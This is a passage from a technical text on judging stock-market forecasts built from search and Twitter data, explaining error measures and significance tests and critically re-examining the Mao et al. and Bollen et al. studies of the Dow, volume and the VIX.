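| 5 | 25 | 24 | 24.1 | 25.2 | benchmark |
| 6 | 24 | 22 | 23.3 | 23.6 | both |
| 7 | 22 | 23 | 21.7 | 21.8 | neither |
| 8 | 23 | 20 | 22.5 | 22.1 | both |
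| 9 | 20 | 19 | 20.1 | 20.2 | neither |
| 10 | 19 | 20 | 19.3 | 18.9 | benchmark |

### Percentage errors and their traps

The most common measure in this literature is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. With y for the actual value, f for the forecast and N for the number of test days, it is

MAPE = (100/N) × Σ |y − f| / |y|

On day 4 the benchmark misses by 3.3 points out of 25, which is 13.2%. The extended model misses by 1.1 points, or 4.4%.

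A low MAPE may reflect the small daily moves of the series more than the skill of the model. A forecast of no change has a MAPE roughly equal to the average daily move, which is about 1% for an index that typically moves 1% a day. Rao and Srivastava (2012), in *Twitter Sentiment Analysis*, report a maximum error of 1.76% and an R-squared of 0.952 for their Dow forecasts, and present these as evidence that tweets predict the market. They say they are forecasting returns, but the figures almost certainly refer to the level of the index, because a return close to zero would have produced an enormous percentage error.

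An R-squared of 0.952 is easy to reach when forecasting the level of an index, because ordinary R-squared compares the forecast's errors with those from predicting the whole period's average every day. If the Dow typically moves 1% a day and is about 5% away from its average for the year, a forecast of no change from the previous day scores roughly 1 − 1²/5² = 0.96. Without the no-change forecast's scores for the same days, the reported scores are not evidence for or against the claim that tweets improve the forecast.

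Taking logarithms makes the MAPE look much smaller. If the Dow is at 40,000, its logarithm is 10.60. A forecast that misses by 1% misses the logarithm by about 0.01, which is 0.094% of 10.60. Mao and colleagues put their data on a log scale before making their weekly forecasts, so their percentage errors for those forecasts are not comparable with errors on the index itself.

MAPE computed on logarithms also depends on the unit. Suppose trading volume is 200 million shares and the forecast is about 10% off. The log error is 0.095 in any unit. If volume is counted in shares, we divide that error by the logarithm of 200,000,000 (19.1) and get 0.5%. If it is counted in millions, we divide by the logarithm of 200 (5.3) and get 1.8%. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, give the general rule that MAPE makes sense only for data with a meaningful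 zero. A price has one, but the zero of a log price is arbitrary, because it falls where the price is 1 in whatever currency or unit the researcher picked.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) can become very large when the forecast is of daily changes. If the Dow rises 0.01% and the forecast was a rise of 0.30%, the error is 0.29 percentage points, or 2,900% of the actual change. A few quiet days like this can dominate the average, and a day with no change makes it infinite. Forecasting zero every day gives a MAPE of 100% as long as the index always moves, so the measure favors models that forecast almost no movement.

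MAPE also treats errors in the two directions differently. If the VIX is 20 and the forecast was 40, the error is 100%. If the VIX is 40 and the forecast was 20, the error is 50%, although both forecasts missed by 20 points. Researchers who pick the model with the lowest MAPE will therefore tend to pick one that forecasts too low, which is the more dangerous mistake with volatility.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids the division by y. It divides the forecast's average miss by the average miss of the no-change forecast on the training data. The benchmark's average miss in the example is 1.4 points. If the VIX moved by an average of 1.6 points a day in the training data, the benchmark's MASE is 0.88. A value below 1 means the forecast's average miss was smaller than that of the no-change forecast on the training data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the measure in *Another look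 at measures of forecast accuracy*, after showing that common percentage errors are often infinite or undefined.

### Squared error, out-of-sample R-squared and QLIKE

Mean squared error is the average of (y − f)². It gives large misses much more weight, since a miss of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a miss of 1. Its units are awkward, so researchers usually turn it into an out-of-sample R-squared. With f₀ for the benchmark's forecast and f₁ for the extended model's, this is

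R² = 1 − Σ(y − f₁)² / Σ(y − f₀)²

Unlike ordinary R-squared, out-of-sample R-squared measures the improvement over the benchmark. It is zero if the online data change nothing and negative if they make the forecast worse. For daily returns it will almost always be tiny, since even the best of the five sentiment tools compared earlier explained only about 0.3% of the variation in next-day returns.

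Squared error is dominated by crises. A forecast that is 10% too low misses by 8 points when the VIX is 80 and by 1.2 points when it is 12, so the first error counts 44 times as much as the second. Researchers who forecast volatility therefore often use QLIKE too, which depends only on the ratio r of the actual variance to the forecast variance:

QLIKE = r − ln r − 1

QLIKE is zero when the forecast is exactly right. If the actual variance is twice the forecast, QLIKE is 2 − 0.693 − 1 = 0.307, and if it is half the forecast, QLIKE is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. A forecast that is too low therefore gives a larger loss than one that is too high by the same factor, which suits anyone who uses the forecast to limit risk. A 10% error gives the same loss in a crisis as in a calm month.

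For the same reason, *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026) notes that a model with the lowest squared error need not have the lowest QLIKE. QLIKE also fails if a forecast is zero or negative, which a linear model can produce. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) and Lis and colleagues replace such forecasts with a tiny positive number. A single replacement can cause a huge QLIKE loss, so the number of replacements is worth reporting.

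Volatility forecasts are also hard to score because nobody observes the true variance. Researchers use a stand-in, such as the day's squared return or realised variance. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, shows that some error measures can then rank a worse forecast above a better one.

Suppose the true variance is 1 every day, returns follow a bell curve, and the researcher scores the forecasts against squared returns. The squared return averages 1, but on half of the days it is below 0.45. The forecast with the lowest mean absolute error is therefore 0.45, less than half of the true variance. If the researcher instead takes the square roots of the forecast and the squared return and uses squared error, the best forecast is 0.64. Across the measures that Patton examined, the forecast that scored best ranged from about a quarter of the true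 variance to three times it. This helps explain why studies that report many measures often find that a different forecast scores best on each.

Patton calls some error measures robust, including squared error on variances and QLIKE. Noise in the stand-in for true variance raises their average value, but in expectation it does not change how they rank forecasts. Realised variance from ten-minute returns is much less noisy than a squared daily return, so it causes less distortion. Forecasts of the VIX avoid the problem because Cboe publishes the value being forecast.

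### Direction

Directional accuracy is the share of days on which the forecast and the actual value lie on the same side of the previous value. In symbols, the forecast for day t is right if

[f(t) − y(t−1)] × [y(t) − y(t−1)] > 0

Mao and colleagues give this formula, but they describe it in words as comparing today's forecast with yesterday's forecast instead of yesterday's actual value. On days 2 to 10 of the example, the benchmark gets six of nine directions right by the formula and three by the verbal rule. The formula is the sensible version, because a forecaster knows yesterday's actual value. It cannot be used to score the no-change forecast, which never predicts a direction.

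The scores for the ten days are:

| Measure | No-change forecast | Benchmark | Extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 7.37% | 6.44% | 5.80% |
| Mean squared error | 3.20 | 2.75 | 1.66 |
| Out-of-sample R² against no change | 0 | 14% | 48% |
| Out-of-sample R² against the benchmark | n/a | 0 | 39% |
| QLIKE (on the squared VIX) | 0.0132 | 0.0117 | 0.0071 |
| Direction right | n/a | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

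The extended model has lower error than the benchmark on every error measure, but it predicts direction less accurately. Most of its advantage in error comes from day 4, when searches raised its forecast and the VIX jumped by 3 points. That day accounts for 89% of the fall in total squared error, and without it the out-of-sample R-squared drops from 39% to 7%. The extended model's forecast was closer than the benchmark's to the actual value on only five of the ten days, a comparison that Armstrong and Collopy call "Percent Better". It lost directional accuracy on days 1, 5 and 10, when the VIX moved by a single point.

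Neither ranking is wrong. A risk manager would prefer the extended model, because it came closer on the day that mattered. Directional accuracy seems more useful to a trader, but it counts a 1-point move as much as a 3-point move. If someone could have traded the VIX itself on either model's forecasts, they would have made 6 points over the ten days.

For the Dow, forecasting a rise every day is a better benchmark for directional accuracy than the usual 50% from a coin toss. With an average daily return of 0.047% and a volatility of 0.65%, a normal distribution implies that the index rises on about 53% of days. That share can be higher in a bull market, so a model that always predicts a rise will beat a coin toss, as will one that always predicts a fall in a falling market.

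VIX forecasts need a different benchmark because the index drifts back towards its average. In the example, the benchmark got seven directions out of ten right by always forecasting a move towards 20.5. A study that reports 65% accuracy for the VIX with search data hasn't shown that the data improve the forecast unless it also reports the autoregressive model's accuracy on the same days.

### How many days a test needs

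The binomial test measures how easily guessing could produce a given number of correct directions. If a guess is right with probability p, the chance of k or more correct out of N is

P = Σ C(N, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j days out of N. For the benchmark's 7 of 10, with p = 0.5, this is 176/1,024, or 17%, so a coin does as well about once in six attempts.

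A test of directional accuracy should use the probability of guessing at least as many days correctly as the model did. Bollen and colleagues, whose best model got 13 of 15 days right, instead calculated the chance of exactly 13, which is 0.32%. The chance of 13 or more is 0.37%, so the error is harmless here, but it would be serious in a long test. Over 620 days, a coin's most likely score is exactly 310, which has a probability of only 3.2%, so this method would make a result no better than chance look significant at the 5% level.

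How long must a test be to tell a forecaster who is right 55% of the time from a coin? Two requirements determine the number. A coin should pass the test no more than 5% of the time, and the real forecaster should pass it at least 80% of the time. The corresponding points on the bell curve are 1.645 and 0.842, which gives

N = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² = (1.241 / 0.05)² ≈ 616

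That is roughly 620 trading days, or two and a half years. The passing score at that length is about 53.3%.

If the benchmark is 53%, the share of rising days calculated above, the denominator shrinks to 0.02 and the number of trading days required rises to about 3,840, or 15 years. This requirement is hard to meet with data from a platform whose users, rules and access prices have changed several times in that period.

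Short tests usually miss modest skill, and they exaggerate it when they detect it. Over 15 days, a forecaster needs 12 correct calls to pass at the 5% level, and one whose true accuracy is 55% gets there only 4% of the time. Any significant result from a test this short therefore shows an accuracy of at least 80%, far above any plausible true value.

### Comparing two models on the same days

The binomial test compares one model with guessing. The paired sign test compares two models, using only the days on which exactly one of them got the direction right, because the other days don't favor either model. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these days. In the ten-day example, the benchmark was right on three of them (days 1, 5 and 10) and the extended model on one (day 4). If the models were equally good, the benchmark would be right on at least three of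 the four days 31% of the time, so its overall lead of 7 correct days to 5 is weak evidence that it is better.

Suppose that over 100 days an extended model gets 56 directions right and the benchmark 52. If the two disagree on 20 days, the extended model is right on 12 of them and the benchmark on 8. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this favorable to the extended model 25% of the time. Readers can't run this test on studies that report only the two totals, because it requires the number of disagreements.

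**Diebold-Mariano.** This test compares the size of the errors. Researchers use it to check whether one set of forecasts has a lower average loss than another by more than chance would explain. For each day they calculate the difference in loss, here in squared error:

d(t) = [y(t) − f₀(t)]² − [y(t) − f₁(t)]²

and then divide its average by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/N), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

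γ₀ is the variance of d, γₖ is its covariance with its own value k days earlier, and h is the number of days ahead that the model forecasts. For one-day forecasts only γ₀ remains. Any loss can replace squared error, including QLIKE.

In small samples the test finds differences too often, so researchers often apply a correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997). The correction, as given in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), multiplies the test statistic by √[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/N)/N] and compares the result with a t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. For one-day forecasts the factor is √[(N−1)/N].

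In the example, the extended model's squared error is 1.08 lower on average. The DM statistic is 1.10, or 1.05 after the correction, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.16. The 39% reduction in squared error is not statistically significant because nearly all of it came from one day, which makes the standard error about as large as the average difference.

Autocorrelation in d(t) is a common cause of false discoveries. If searches help for several weeks during a crisis and do nothing otherwise, the good days cluster, and the sample contains less independent evidence than its number of days suggests. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) simulated 50 forecasts from two equally accurate methods. A test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 5.5% of the time when d(t) was not autocorrelated, and 35% when its autocorrelation was 0.9.

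Allowing for covariances over a much longer span cut the false-alarm rate to 18%. But when d(t) was not autocorrelated, the longer span also reduced the chance of detecting a real difference from 89% to 65%.

Lis and colleagues found that news text improved on their benchmark in only 2 of 33 combinations of stock and horizon, and neither improvement remained significant under the QLIKE loss once they allowed for autocorrelation over a full year.

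**Clark-West.** Nested models are a problem for the Diebold-Mariano test. If searches are useless, the true c's are zero and the models are identical, but the estimated c's are never exactly zero, so they add noise to the forecast. Estimating k extra coefficients on R days raises squared error by a fraction of about k/R. For seven lags of a search series and 250 days, that is about 2.8%. If the information in searches can reduce squared error by 0.3%, as the earlier sentiment correlation suggests, the extended model will still forecast worse.

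Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, add this expected loss back. They replace d(t) with

w(t) = [y(t) − f₀(t)]² − {[y(t) − f₁(t)]² − [f₀(t) − f₁(t)]²}

The last term is the squared gap between the two forecasts, which measures the noise from the extra coefficients. The forecaster divides the average of w by its standard error and concludes that the online series helps if the result exceeds 1.282 (10% test) or 1.645 (5% test). The test is one-sided because the question is whether the online series adds anything.

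Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra variables were useless. In the median set, a test that should give a false alarm 10% of the time did so less than 1% of the time without the adjustment and about 8% of the time with it. Because the unadjusted test gives so few false alarms, it will also miss many real effects.

In the ten-day example, the average of w is 1.82. The adjustment raises the statistic from 1.05 to 1.24, just short of the 10% threshold, but day 4 still accounts for most of the result.

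A Clark-West result can be significant even when the extended model forecasts worse than the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark's mean squared error is 1.00, the extended model's is 1.02 and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.05. The average of w is then 1.00 − (1.02 − 0.05) = +0.03, which could be significant in a long test. A significant result would mean that searches contain some information, but the model needs more data, or fewer coefficients, to use it.

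Researchers who want to know whether searches have any predictive content should use Clark-West. It works only with squared error, so it cannot support a claim about QLIKE or MAPE. Someone deciding which forecast to use tomorrow needs to compare the unadjusted errors, which Diebold-Mariano does. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that Diebold and Mariano did not originally intend their test for comparing models.

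**Pesaran-Timmermann.** This test is for direction. It corrects the yardstick for how often the market rises and how often the model forecasts a rise. Let p be the share of days on which the market rose and q the share for which the model forecast a rise. If the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, the expected share of correct directions would be

P* = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the market rises on 60% of days and the model says "up" on 90%, P* is 0.54 + 0.04 = 58%. A score of 58% then shows no skill, although it would easily beat a coin in a long test. With P for the actual share correct, the statistic is

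PT = (P − P*) / √(V₁ − V₂)

V₁ = P*(1 − P*)/N

V₂ = [(2p − 1)²q(1 − q) + (2q − 1)²p(1 − p)]/N + 4pq(1 − p)(1 − q)/N²

V₁ is the sampling variance of P, and V₂ is the sampling variance of the estimate of P*. The forecaster compares PT with 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test.

In the example, the VIX rose on five of the ten days, so P* is 50% for both models. PT is 1.36 for the benchmark and 0 for the extended model, but ten days are too few for the bell-curve approximation. If a model forecasts "up" every day, the numerator and denominator are both zero and PT is undefined. This is reasonable, since the model's forecasts don't distinguish one day from another.

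The standard version assumes that each day's outcome is independent of the previous day's. This is roughly true of the Dow's direction but not of the direction of a series that keeps returning to its average. A pooled version covers several series at once. *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023) applies it to monthly forecasts for 28 of the 30 Dow stocks.

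These tests assume that the researcher chose the model before seeing the test days. A researcher who tries fifty search terms and reports the best one also needs to correct for the number of terms tried. A forecast can have a good average over ten years even if its gain ended after the first two, so its stability over time needs testing too.

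## One study from start to finish: the Dow, trading volume and the VIX

The 2011 study by Mao and colleagues is a good case for these tests because it covers the Dow, trading volume and the VIX and includes enough numbers for readers to redo some of the calculations. Earlier researchers had usually paired one online source with one market series, so their results were hard to compare. Mao and colleagues tested Google searches, tweets, news headlines and investor surveys together.

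### The data

The weekly analysis covers 196 weeks, from January 2008 to September 2011. Mao and colleagues started with eight queries, including "dow jones", "stock to buy" and "bearish", and added related terms that Google suggested. The final list has 26 terms, including "finance" and "stock market crash". For comparison, they used Investor Intelligence, a weekly rating of how bullish more than a hundred investment newsletters are.

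The daily analysis covers the 456 calendar days from 1 July 2010 to 29 September 2011. Mao and colleagues had only weekly search data, so they used a random sample of 15–30% of all public tweets instead. They built four daily series:

- the bullish share of tweets, based on the words "bullish" and "bearish"
- the number of tweets containing the 26 search terms
- the share of negative words in headlines from eight news outlets
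- the Daily Sentiment Index, a survey of futures traders.

The tweet count is the weakest of these. If the sample grew from 15% to 30% of all tweets, the count would double even if people posted as before. Twitter was also growing. Google divides its search counts by total searches, but Mao and colleagues don't mention doing the same for tweets. The lack of this adjustment may be why the tweet count correlates positively with the level of the Dow (+0.45), while weekly searches for similar terms have a strong negative correlation with it.

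The bullish share avoids this problem because it is a ratio, but it is based on few tweets. *Quantifying the effects of online bullishness on international financial markets* (Mao, Counts and Bollen, 2015), by the same researchers, reports an average of only about 280 bullish or bearish tweets a day from 2010 to 2012. With 280 tweets, the random error in the share is about 3 percentage points.

### Correlations and Granger tests

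For each market series, Mao and colleagues kept the search term with the strongest correlation. The table shows these terms and the p-values of the Granger tests in both directions. All series are in logarithms.

| Market series | Search term | Correlation | Searches help predict the market (p at 1, 2, 3 weeks) | Market helps predict searches (p at 1, 2, 3 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIX | "DJIA" | 0.88 | 0.003, 0.020, 0.009 | 0.005, 0.0004, 0.001 |
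| Dow | "Dow Jones Industrial Average" | −0.77 | 0.0008, 0.0015, 0.0009 | 0.207, 0.040, 0.096 |
| Trading volume | "Finance" | 0.70 | 0.020, 0.028, 0.101 | 0.409, 0.705, 0.843 |

The correlation of 0.88 means that search volume and the VIX share about 77% of their variation. But both series are persistent, both jumped in the 2008 crisis, and the correlation compares them in the same week, so it is not evidence that searches can forecast the VIX.

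The Granger tests are better evidence. Searches and the VIX each helped to predict the other. The evidence that searches helped to predict the Dow is much stronger than the evidence that the Dow helped to predict searches. The newsletter ratings did not help to predict the VIX (p between 0.40 and 0.85), but the VIX strongly predicted the ratings. Mao and colleagues conclude that the newsletter survey lags the market.

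We can use the F statistic from the previous section to convert the p-values into a size of improvement. With three lags, the Dow's p-value of 0.0009 implies that searches cut the squared error by about 8% and the typical error by about 4%. For the VIX, the reductions are about 6% and 3%. These gains are real but small, and they are in-sample.

### The weekly forecasts

Mao and colleagues then forecast each of the last 20 weeks, from mid-May to the end of September 2011, one week ahead. The benchmark used the previous three weeks of the market series, or the previous two for trading volume. The extended model added the same number of weeks of search data.

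| Market series | MAPE, benchmark | MAPE, with searches | Direction right, benchmark | Direction right, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 0.253% | 0.244% | 11 of 20 (55%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Trading volume | 0.386% | 0.366% | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| VIX | 4.560% | 4.148% | 11 of 20 (55%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

An average error of 0.25% would be remarkably low for a weekly forecast of the Dow, especially in 2011. The index lost 6.4% in the week ending 23 September, according to CNNMoney's *Dow's worst week since October 2008* (2011), but the largest weekly error for the Dow in Mao and colleagues' chart is only about 0.7%. If these errors were ordinary percentages, the models would have had to forecast most of the September fall.

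The errors are almost certainly percentages of the logarithm of the index, because Mao and colleagues took logarithms before forecasting. On that scale, a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.7% in the September week, which fits the chart.

With the Dow at 11,500, whose logarithm is 9.35, the average error becomes about 2.4% for the benchmark and 2.3% with searches, an improvement of about 10 index points. For trading volume, the errors become roughly 8.5% and 8.1%. With the VIX at 25, they become about 15% and 13%, an improvement of a third of a point. The VIX has the largest gain on either scale.

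Directional accuracy for the Dow rose from 55% to 70%, which looks more impressive but is a difference of only three weeks. Mao and colleagues report only the totals, so a paired sign test has to assume how many weeks each model got right when the other was wrong. In the best case for searches, the extended model was right in three weeks when the benchmark was wrong, and never the reverse. Two equally good models would produce that result with probability (1/2)³ = 0.125. If the split was four weeks to one, the probability of a result at least that favorable is 0.19. For the VIX, the best case is two weeks to none, with probability 0.25.

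Comparing the extended model with a coin does not help much either, because a coin gets at least 14 of 20 directions right 5.8% of the time. The Dow was also falling for much of the test. Financial Planning's *Investors dump stocks to close out brutal trading week* reports that it fell in five of the six weeks to 19 August, so a model that always forecast a fall would have been right in those five. It is unclear whether Mao and colleagues scored direction by their formula or by their verbal description.

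Mao and colleagues made some of their forecasting choices using data from the test weeks. They picked the search terms by their correlation over all 196 weeks, and they chose two lags for trading volume from Granger tests that appear to cover the same period. Picking the terms this way probably did little harm, since "DJIA", "Dow Jones" and "Dow" all have correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 with the VIX. A bigger problem is that they didn't include a no-change forecast as a baseline.

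The Dow's MAPE fell by 3.6%, about what the in-sample fit implies. The VIX's MAPE fell by 9%, about three times what the fit implies, so the 20 weeks were probably unusually favorable to the search data.

### The week of 15 August 2011

Mao and colleagues single out the week of 15–19 August 2011, when the extended model's error dropped well below the benchmark's. The Dow fell by more than 450 points that week, or 4%, and the VIX reached 43.05. They suggest that search data may be especially useful in volatile markets.

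One such week can account for a large part of the average gain. The Dow's MAPE, averaged over 20 weeks, improved by 0.009 percentage points, so the weekly improvements add up to 0.18 points. Mao and colleagues show the weekly errors only in a chart, but in a hypothetical case where the error in the August week fell from 0.45% to 0.27%, the other 19 weeks would show no net improvement. They acknowledge that the benchmark was more accurate in several weeks.

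The searches probably helped because the turmoil had started earlier. The VIX had already reached its highest close of the year, 48.00, on 8 August, according to ConvexTrade's *VIX in 2011*. The benchmark would have forecast a fall back towards the average, while heavy searching that week would have kept the extended model's forecast higher. The VIX then rose again. This would be a useful contribution, but it is a single case that the researchers picked out after seeing the errors.

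Their claim that trading volume that week was significantly higher than the week before is also doubtful. International Business Times' *Wild week on Wall Street ends with subdued gains* describes the earlier week as the busiest since October 2008. On Wednesday 17 August, about 3.9 billion shares changed hands on the New York Stock Exchange, less than half the previous week's average, according to CNNMoney's *Trading slows after week of market mayhem* (2011). Trading must have increased when the Dow fell more than 400 points the next day, but a rise for the whole week seems unlikely.

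### The daily forecasts

The daily test covered the 30 days from 31 August to 29 September 2011. The benchmark used the previous seven days of the market series. The extended model also used seven days of each of the four series, which added 28 coefficients.

| Market series | MAPE, benchmark | MAPE, with online data and survey | Direction right, benchmark | Direction right, with online data and survey |
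|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 1.00% | 0.97% | 15 of 30 (50%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Trading volume | 7.24% | 7.56% | 14 of 30 (47%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| VIX | 4.00% | 3.88% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

These errors appear to be ordinary percentages, because otherwise the Dow would have been four times as hard to forecast one day ahead as one week ahead.

The Dow's improvement of 0.03 percentage points equals about 3 points on the index. The error for trading volume increased, although the extended model predicted volume's direction correctly on four more days. At best, the paired sign test gives p = 0.0625 each for the Dow and volume, and 0.25 for the VIX. None of these results would be significant at the 5% level, even if all 30 days were independent.

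Mao and colleagues write that the improvement "is not highly significant". They suggest that the extreme volatility of August and September 2011 may be the reason, and that their linear models may be too simple. Adding 28 useless coefficients, estimated on about 420 days, would be expected to make a typical error about 3% larger. The extended model's errors for the Dow and the VIX were instead 3% smaller, so the added series may contain some information. But we can't tell which series helped, because they were all added at once.

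It is also unclear when the survey data end. Mao and colleagues' table of data sources gives 5 September 2011 as the last day of the Daily Sentiment Index, but their text gives 29 September. If the table is right, the model had no current survey readings for most of the test, but the table's date may simply be a mistake.

### Weekends with prices

The 30 test days are calendar days. They include eight weekend days and Labor Day, 5 September, so the market was open on only 21. Mao and colleagues filled in the missing market values by "linearly extrapolating" them, and how they did this affects the test.

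Suppose the Dow closes at 10,950 on Thursday, 11,000 on Friday and 11,300 on Monday. Strict extrapolation extends the line from Thursday through Friday, which gives 11,050 on Saturday and 11,100 on Sunday. These values are artificial but use no information from after Friday. Interpolation draws a line between Friday and Monday, which gives 11,100 on Saturday and 11,200 on Sunday. A researcher can calculate these values only after Monday's close.

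Interpolation leaks Monday's price into the forecast. A model that uses the values for Saturday and Sunday can calculate 2 × 11,200 − 11,100 = 11,300 and forecast Monday's close perfectly. A regression fitted to all seven days won't follow this rule exactly, because it fails from Tuesday to Friday, but its forecasts for Sunday and Monday still use prices that nobody knew at the time.

Which method they used is unclear. In the earlier Twitter mood study, which shares two of its three researchers with this one, Bollen and colleagues wrote that they did not linearly extrapolate "to fill the gaps" left by weekends and holidays. Filling a gap suggests drawing a line between the days on either side, so they may have meant "interpolate".

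If they did interpolate, both models had the same leak, since both used past values of the Dow. It would make both models' errors too small without necessarily favoring the extended model. Interpolation would also distort the directional scores by turning the Dow's move from Friday to Monday into three equal daily moves in the same direction, and the move from Friday to Tuesday over the Labor Day weekend into four. The extended model's lead on the Dow is four days, so a single long weekend could account for it.

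The daily regressions also used the filled days. Mao and colleagues' main regression has 43 coefficients and 406 degrees of freedom, so it used 449 observations, which is the 456 calendar days minus the seven needed for the lags. Trading days alone would have given little more than 300.

### The regression for daily returns

The study's most striking result comes from this regression, which forecasts the Dow's daily log return from seven days of past returns, the three online series, the Daily Sentiment Index and the VIX. The adjusted R-squared, which penalizes extra variables, rises from 0.092 with past returns alone to 0.200. Mao and colleagues conclude that the sentiment indicators account for an additional 11% of the variation in returns.

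That 11% overstates the contribution of the sentiment indicators, because the larger regression also adds the VIX. The VIX from two days earlier is one of the significant predictors, so some of the improvement comes from it. A fair comparison would include the VIX in the benchmark too. This in-sample gain is also far larger than the roughly 0.3% from the best of the five scoring tools compared earlier.

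The choice of search terms may explain part of the gap. The count of tweets for all 26 terms had a correlation of only −0.09 with the same day's return. Mao and colleagues then averaged the terms with the most significant correlations, including "DJIA", "stocks decline" and "financial market", which gave a series with a correlation of −0.30. They used this series in the Granger tests and the regression, on the same days they had used to choose the terms.

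Selecting the eight counts with the most negative correlations would produce a negative correlation even from random noise. If the 26 counts were independent noise over about 450 days, each would typically have a correlation with returns about 0.05 away from zero, and the average of the eight most negative would have a correlation of about −0.15. Real tweet counts move together, which reduces this effect, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the −0.30. Terms such as "stocks decline" should also have a negative same-day correlation because people post them when the market falls, but that doesn't make them useful for forecasting.

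Nine of the regression's 42 predictors are significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about two. The bullish share has a coefficient of +0.170 at one day and −0.164 at two days, measured in standard deviations. A rise in bullishness is therefore followed by a higher return the next day and a lower one the day after, and the two effects almost cancel. This fits the idea that mood moves prices temporarily.

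In the 2015 study, the researchers counted tweets by Greenwich Mean Time, so each day's count included posts written after the New York market had closed. If they did the same in 2011, after-hours news may also explain part of the one-day effect.

### Longer tests of the same measures

In 2015, Mao and colleagues addressed the timing problem by measuring returns from the market's opening to its close. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in Twitter bullishness was followed by a Dow return about 0.13 percentage points higher the next day, compared with an average daily return of 0.035%. The effect remained after they controlled for the VIX, trading volume and the Daily Sentiment Index. Their result makes after-hours news a less likely explanation for the 2011 result, but the data overlap with the earlier sample and the regression is again in-sample.

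Google searches did worse. Over 313 weeks from 2007 to 2012, the balance between searches for "bull market" and "bear market" did not help to predict the Dow's weekly return, although returns did predict the searches. Mao and colleagues suggest that a week is long enough for the market to absorb any information in the searches. The result does not directly contradict the earlier weekly forecasts, because these searches measure sentiment, while the 2011 search terms mostly measured attention.

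The best comparison for an out-of-sample test of the bullish share is *On the Predictability of Stock Market Behavior using StockTwits Sentiment* (Oliveira, Cortez and Areal). They criticized the 2011 study for making too few forecasts (20 and 30). Using posts from StockTwits, a social network for investors, they calculated nearly the same ratio for five large companies and the S&P 500 from June 2010 to October 2012. They fitted their models on rolling windows of 100, 200 or 300 days, which left 305 to 505 daily forecasts.

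Adding the bullish share to the previous day's return did not lower the root mean squared error in any of the 18 combinations of asset and window. For the S&P 500 with a 100-day window, the error rose from 0.0119 to 0.0121. A forecast of zero return would have a MAPE of 100%, and every model's was higher. The tests cover most of the same period as the 2011 study, and the posts come from people who follow the market closely, so any large next-day effect of the bullish share should have been visible.

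## Twitter mood and the direction of the Dow

Before Mao and Bollen counted "bullish" and "bearish" tweets, they tried to forecast the Dow from tweets that had nothing to do with the stock market. They reasoned that a nervous public invests differently from a relaxed one, so the general mood might show up in prices a few days later. Bollen and colleagues released the study in October 2010 and published it in a journal in 2011. The abstract reported 87.6% accuracy in predicting whether the Dow would rise or fall each day. Within months of the release, a London firm was raising money for a hedge fund that would trade on the method. The study had 2,514 Google Scholar citations by April 2017, according to Lachanski and Pav.

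### From a questionnaire to a daily mood score

Bollen and colleagues collected 9,853,498 public tweets posted by about 2.7 million users between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They kept only tweets with phrases people use to describe themselves, such as "I feel", "I'm" and "makes me", and dropped any with a web link to avoid spam. They dated the tweets by GMT, so each day's mood includes some posts from after the New York close.

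Bollen and colleagues scored the tweets with two tools. OpinionFinder is public software with lists of 2,718 positive and 4,912 negative words, and its daily score is the ratio of positive to negative tweets. They thought a single scale was too crude to capture human mood, so they also built a second tool, GPOMS.

GPOMS is based on the Profile of Mood States, a psychological questionnaire with 72 mood words in six scales. Each scale has six words for each extreme. Bollen and colleagues call the scales Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. Calm, for example, runs from "composed", "serene" and "relaxed" to "tense", "jittery" and "anxious".

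Few tweets contain any of the 72 words, so Bollen and colleagues expanded the list to 964 terms by adding those that often appear beside the original words in a Google collection of four- and five-word sequences, drawn from about a trillion words of web text. When an added term appears in a tweet, it counts towards the original word's scale, weighted by how often the two appear together. If "exam" often appeared beside "nervous", for example, a tweet about an exam would lower that day's Calm score.

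Bollen and colleagues checked their mood-tracking tools against the presidential election of 4 November 2008 and Thanksgiving. Calm fell sharply the day before the election and recovered on election day, and Happy jumped on Thanksgiving. This shows that the scores respond to major events, but the study had no independent measure of public mood to compare them with. Calm was not significantly related to OpinionFinder's score, so it seems to measure something different from general cheerfulness.

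Other researchers cannot rebuild the Calm series exactly. Lachanski and Pav had no access to the algorithm, and their copy of the questionnaire lacks the "scoring table" that Bollen and colleagues mention. Bollen and colleagues also used only 342,255 of the tweets in their main tests and don't explain how they selected them. Lachanski and Pav found 787,715 tweets with mood content in the same months.

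### The Granger tests

Bollen and colleagues ran Granger tests on the daily change in the Dow, in points, from 28 February to 3 November 2008. They stopped there to keep the election and Thanksgiving out of the data. The table gives the p-values for the seven mood series when the tests use one to seven days of past values.

| Mood series | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days | 6 days | 7 days |
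|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionFinder | 0.085 | 0.268 | 0.436 | 0.218 | 0.300 | 0.446 | 0.620 |
| Calm | 0.272 | **0.013** | **0.022** | **0.030** | **0.036** | 0.065 | 0.157 |
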